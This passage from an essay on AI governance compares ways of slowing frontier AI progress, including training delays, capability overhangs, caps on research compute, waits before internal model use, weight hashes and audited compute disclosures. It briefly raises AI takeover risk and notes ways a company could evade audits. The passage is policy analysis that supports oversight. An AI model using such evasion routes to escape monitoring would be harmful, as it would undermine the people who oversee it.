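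Postponing a training run has even less effect if research continues. Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Lifland estimates that this sets back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. The Straits Times reports that Amodei says the company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and that it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. A delay could be worthwhile even if it hardly changed the date of superintelligence, as long as the company used it to test the model.

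### Overhang

A limit can slow progress and still lead to a larger step later, because progress can build up unused while the limit is in force. This unused progress is called an overhang. If a company drops the limit, or a regulator relaxes it, the company can use the whole overhang at once.

If developers agree not to train models below a certain pretraining loss, they may still keep buying chips and looking for better training methods. At the ninefold yearly growth in effective compute from Anthropic's example, a developer that waited two years under the limit could then train a model with 81 times the effective compute of its last one, which is more than three of Anthropic's old fourfold steps in a single training run. The limit would have provided more time, but the developer would have skipped the gradual testing that small steps allow.

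Larsen and colleagues add that unused methods can leak or be stolen, which would speed up competitors who never accepted the limit. They still favour the limit, partly because it might last or developers might lift it gradually. Gradual lifting best suits a plan based on small steps. Developers would relax the loss limit by the equivalent of one fourfold step, run a full assessment, and relax it again only if the model passed.

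Almost every way of slowing AI creates some overhang, but the kind differs.

| Limit | What builds up unused | If the limit ends suddenly |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on pretraining loss | Training methods, and chips bought for larger runs | A large step after one training run |
| Cap on research compute | Chips that could be doing research | Faster research at once, better models later |
| Wait before using a model in research | Finished models | Better models start work the same day |
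| Permanent ban on using models above a set capability in research | Finished models, for as long as the ban lasts | The same, but with a much larger gain |

A fixed-length wait limits the overhang. At 14 points a year, ending a 60-day wait would release about 2.3 points of capability, whereas ending a ban after a year could release about 14. A loss cap doesn't limit the overhang in this way, but it would leave a smaller one than a cap on general capability, because RL and other post-training could continue. Larsen and colleagues also want limits on research into pretraining methods, so that fewer unused methods accumulate.

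### Caps on research compute

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping the share of a company's computing power that goes to improving AI capabilities. The paper's illustrative company uses 64 percent of its computing power for this work and 19 percent for serving customers. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", the period in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. That is much longer than the simulated delay from a 60-day wait, though the two delays are measured to different milestones. Larsen and Dean think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to agree on something more durable.

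A formula in Tadepalli (2026), *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, helps explain the difference. It takes software progress to be proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45,

where labour includes work done by AI. Cutting the compute share from 64 to 15 percent multiplies the rate of progress by (15/64)^0.45, or 0.52, so research slows by almost half on the first day. The true effect might be larger, since the cap also restricts the compute that AI researchers run on. By comparison, withholding a model that would have made research labour 30 percent more productive lowers the rate by only 13 percent.

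Tadepalli also argues that compute contributed more to Anthropic's recent acceleration than METR estimated. METR attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, but Tadepalli finds that the AI share falls below half after he accounts for the extra research compute that the company would have had reason to buy. If he is right, the case for capping compute is stronger.

elifland and romeo rate compute caps as about as good as deployment lags or slightly better. Caps slow progress immediately and lags do more over the long term, so they would ideally combine the two. A combination would also deal with one weakness of each. A company under a compute cap could still put a startlingly capable new model to work on the day it finished training, and a company under a lag alone could buy more chips to make up for its older models.

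A company may be able to reduce risk almost as much without slowing capability research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modelled a company that can take computing power for safety research from customers rather than from capability research. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, taking computing power from customers early on reduces it to 51 percent without delaying any capability. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research reduced the chance by less than one further percentage point. The starting risk and the productivity of safety research are assumptions, so the result mainly shows that a slowdown's value depends on how much safety work the company does during it.

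### Rules that cover several axes

No single limit covers every axis, so a plan based on small steps would probably need several.

| Rule | Axes it covers | How someone could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on both loss and a capability index | Pretraining through loss; the others if the tests draw out the gains | An auditor measures loss on a secret text and runs the tests |
| A wait for each new set of weights | Pretraining, RL compute and environments | The developer files a fingerprint of the weights with an auditor |
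| A cap on research compute | Pretraining, RL, generating environments, and inference used for research | An auditor inspects records of what every chip did |
| An assessment of the whole system | Inference compute, tools and scaffolds | A tester repeats the assessment with the stated scaffold and token budget |
| Reports of unusually heavy use | Inference compute on rented chips | The cloud provider keeps usage records |

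The first rule adds a capability index to Pachocki's loss limit. Kaplan's figures suggest the index is needed to detect gains from RL. The developer has to agree in advance what happens when only one limit is crossed, and a cautious rule would require stopping at whichever limit is reached first.

annawang suggests that developers wait a set number of days after filing the hash of each version of a covered model before using that version internally for anything beyond safety testing. A hash is a short code calculated from the exact weights, so even a slight change to them produces a different one. The auditor can therefore check that the weights in use are the ones whose hash was filed, without having to see them beforehand. But a new tool, system prompt or thinking budget leaves the hash unchanged. The developer could train the next version during the wait. annawang allows this partly because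 blocking training would leave an overhang of unused methods, and partly because it would lead developers to submit fewer versions for testing.

A hash also can't show that a company isn't running another model elsewhere. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost any limit on research, including a wait, requires a check on all of a company's computing power. Otherwise the company could do the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors.

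The full version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how such a check might work. The company logs each job's chip-hours and other details, such as its user, model or data. AI systems and people sort the jobs into capability research and other work, and the company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks. The company also describes about 30 projects chosen at random from those it classified as other work, and an outside auditor verifies the whole disclosure.

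Dean and Larsen concede that a company determined to cheat could get around this basic version, for example by using outside chips or mislabelling its research. They think further measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all the company's compute, a company that reported 15 percent could be using 21 percent, two fifths more than the cap allows. Classifying research is also hard because some work improves both safety and capability. They count such work as capability research.

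A regulator could try to cover outsiders' scaffolds and heavy inference with the whole-system tests implied by Goemans and colleagues' advice and the cloud-provider controls in Ansari's review. Neither would reveal gains made on private machines or with a government's classified data.

Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes that no model should help build its successor until the public has been able to use it for at least 90 days. Outsiders could use that time to notice failures and to try their own scaffolds, which would reveal some of the gains they can add. Anyone could check the release date. Patel answers the objection that some models may be too dangerous to release by arguing that a company that can't trust its monitoring when the public uses a model shouldn't rely on it when the model is building its successor.

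The reply is strong for monitoring failures but weaker for misuse, because a model might do its developer's research faithfully and still help a stranger attack a hospital. Patel would let companies add safeguards before release, and even have the public version refuse advanced AI research. But the more the public version differs from the one the company runs internally, the less 90 days of public use would reveal about the internal model.
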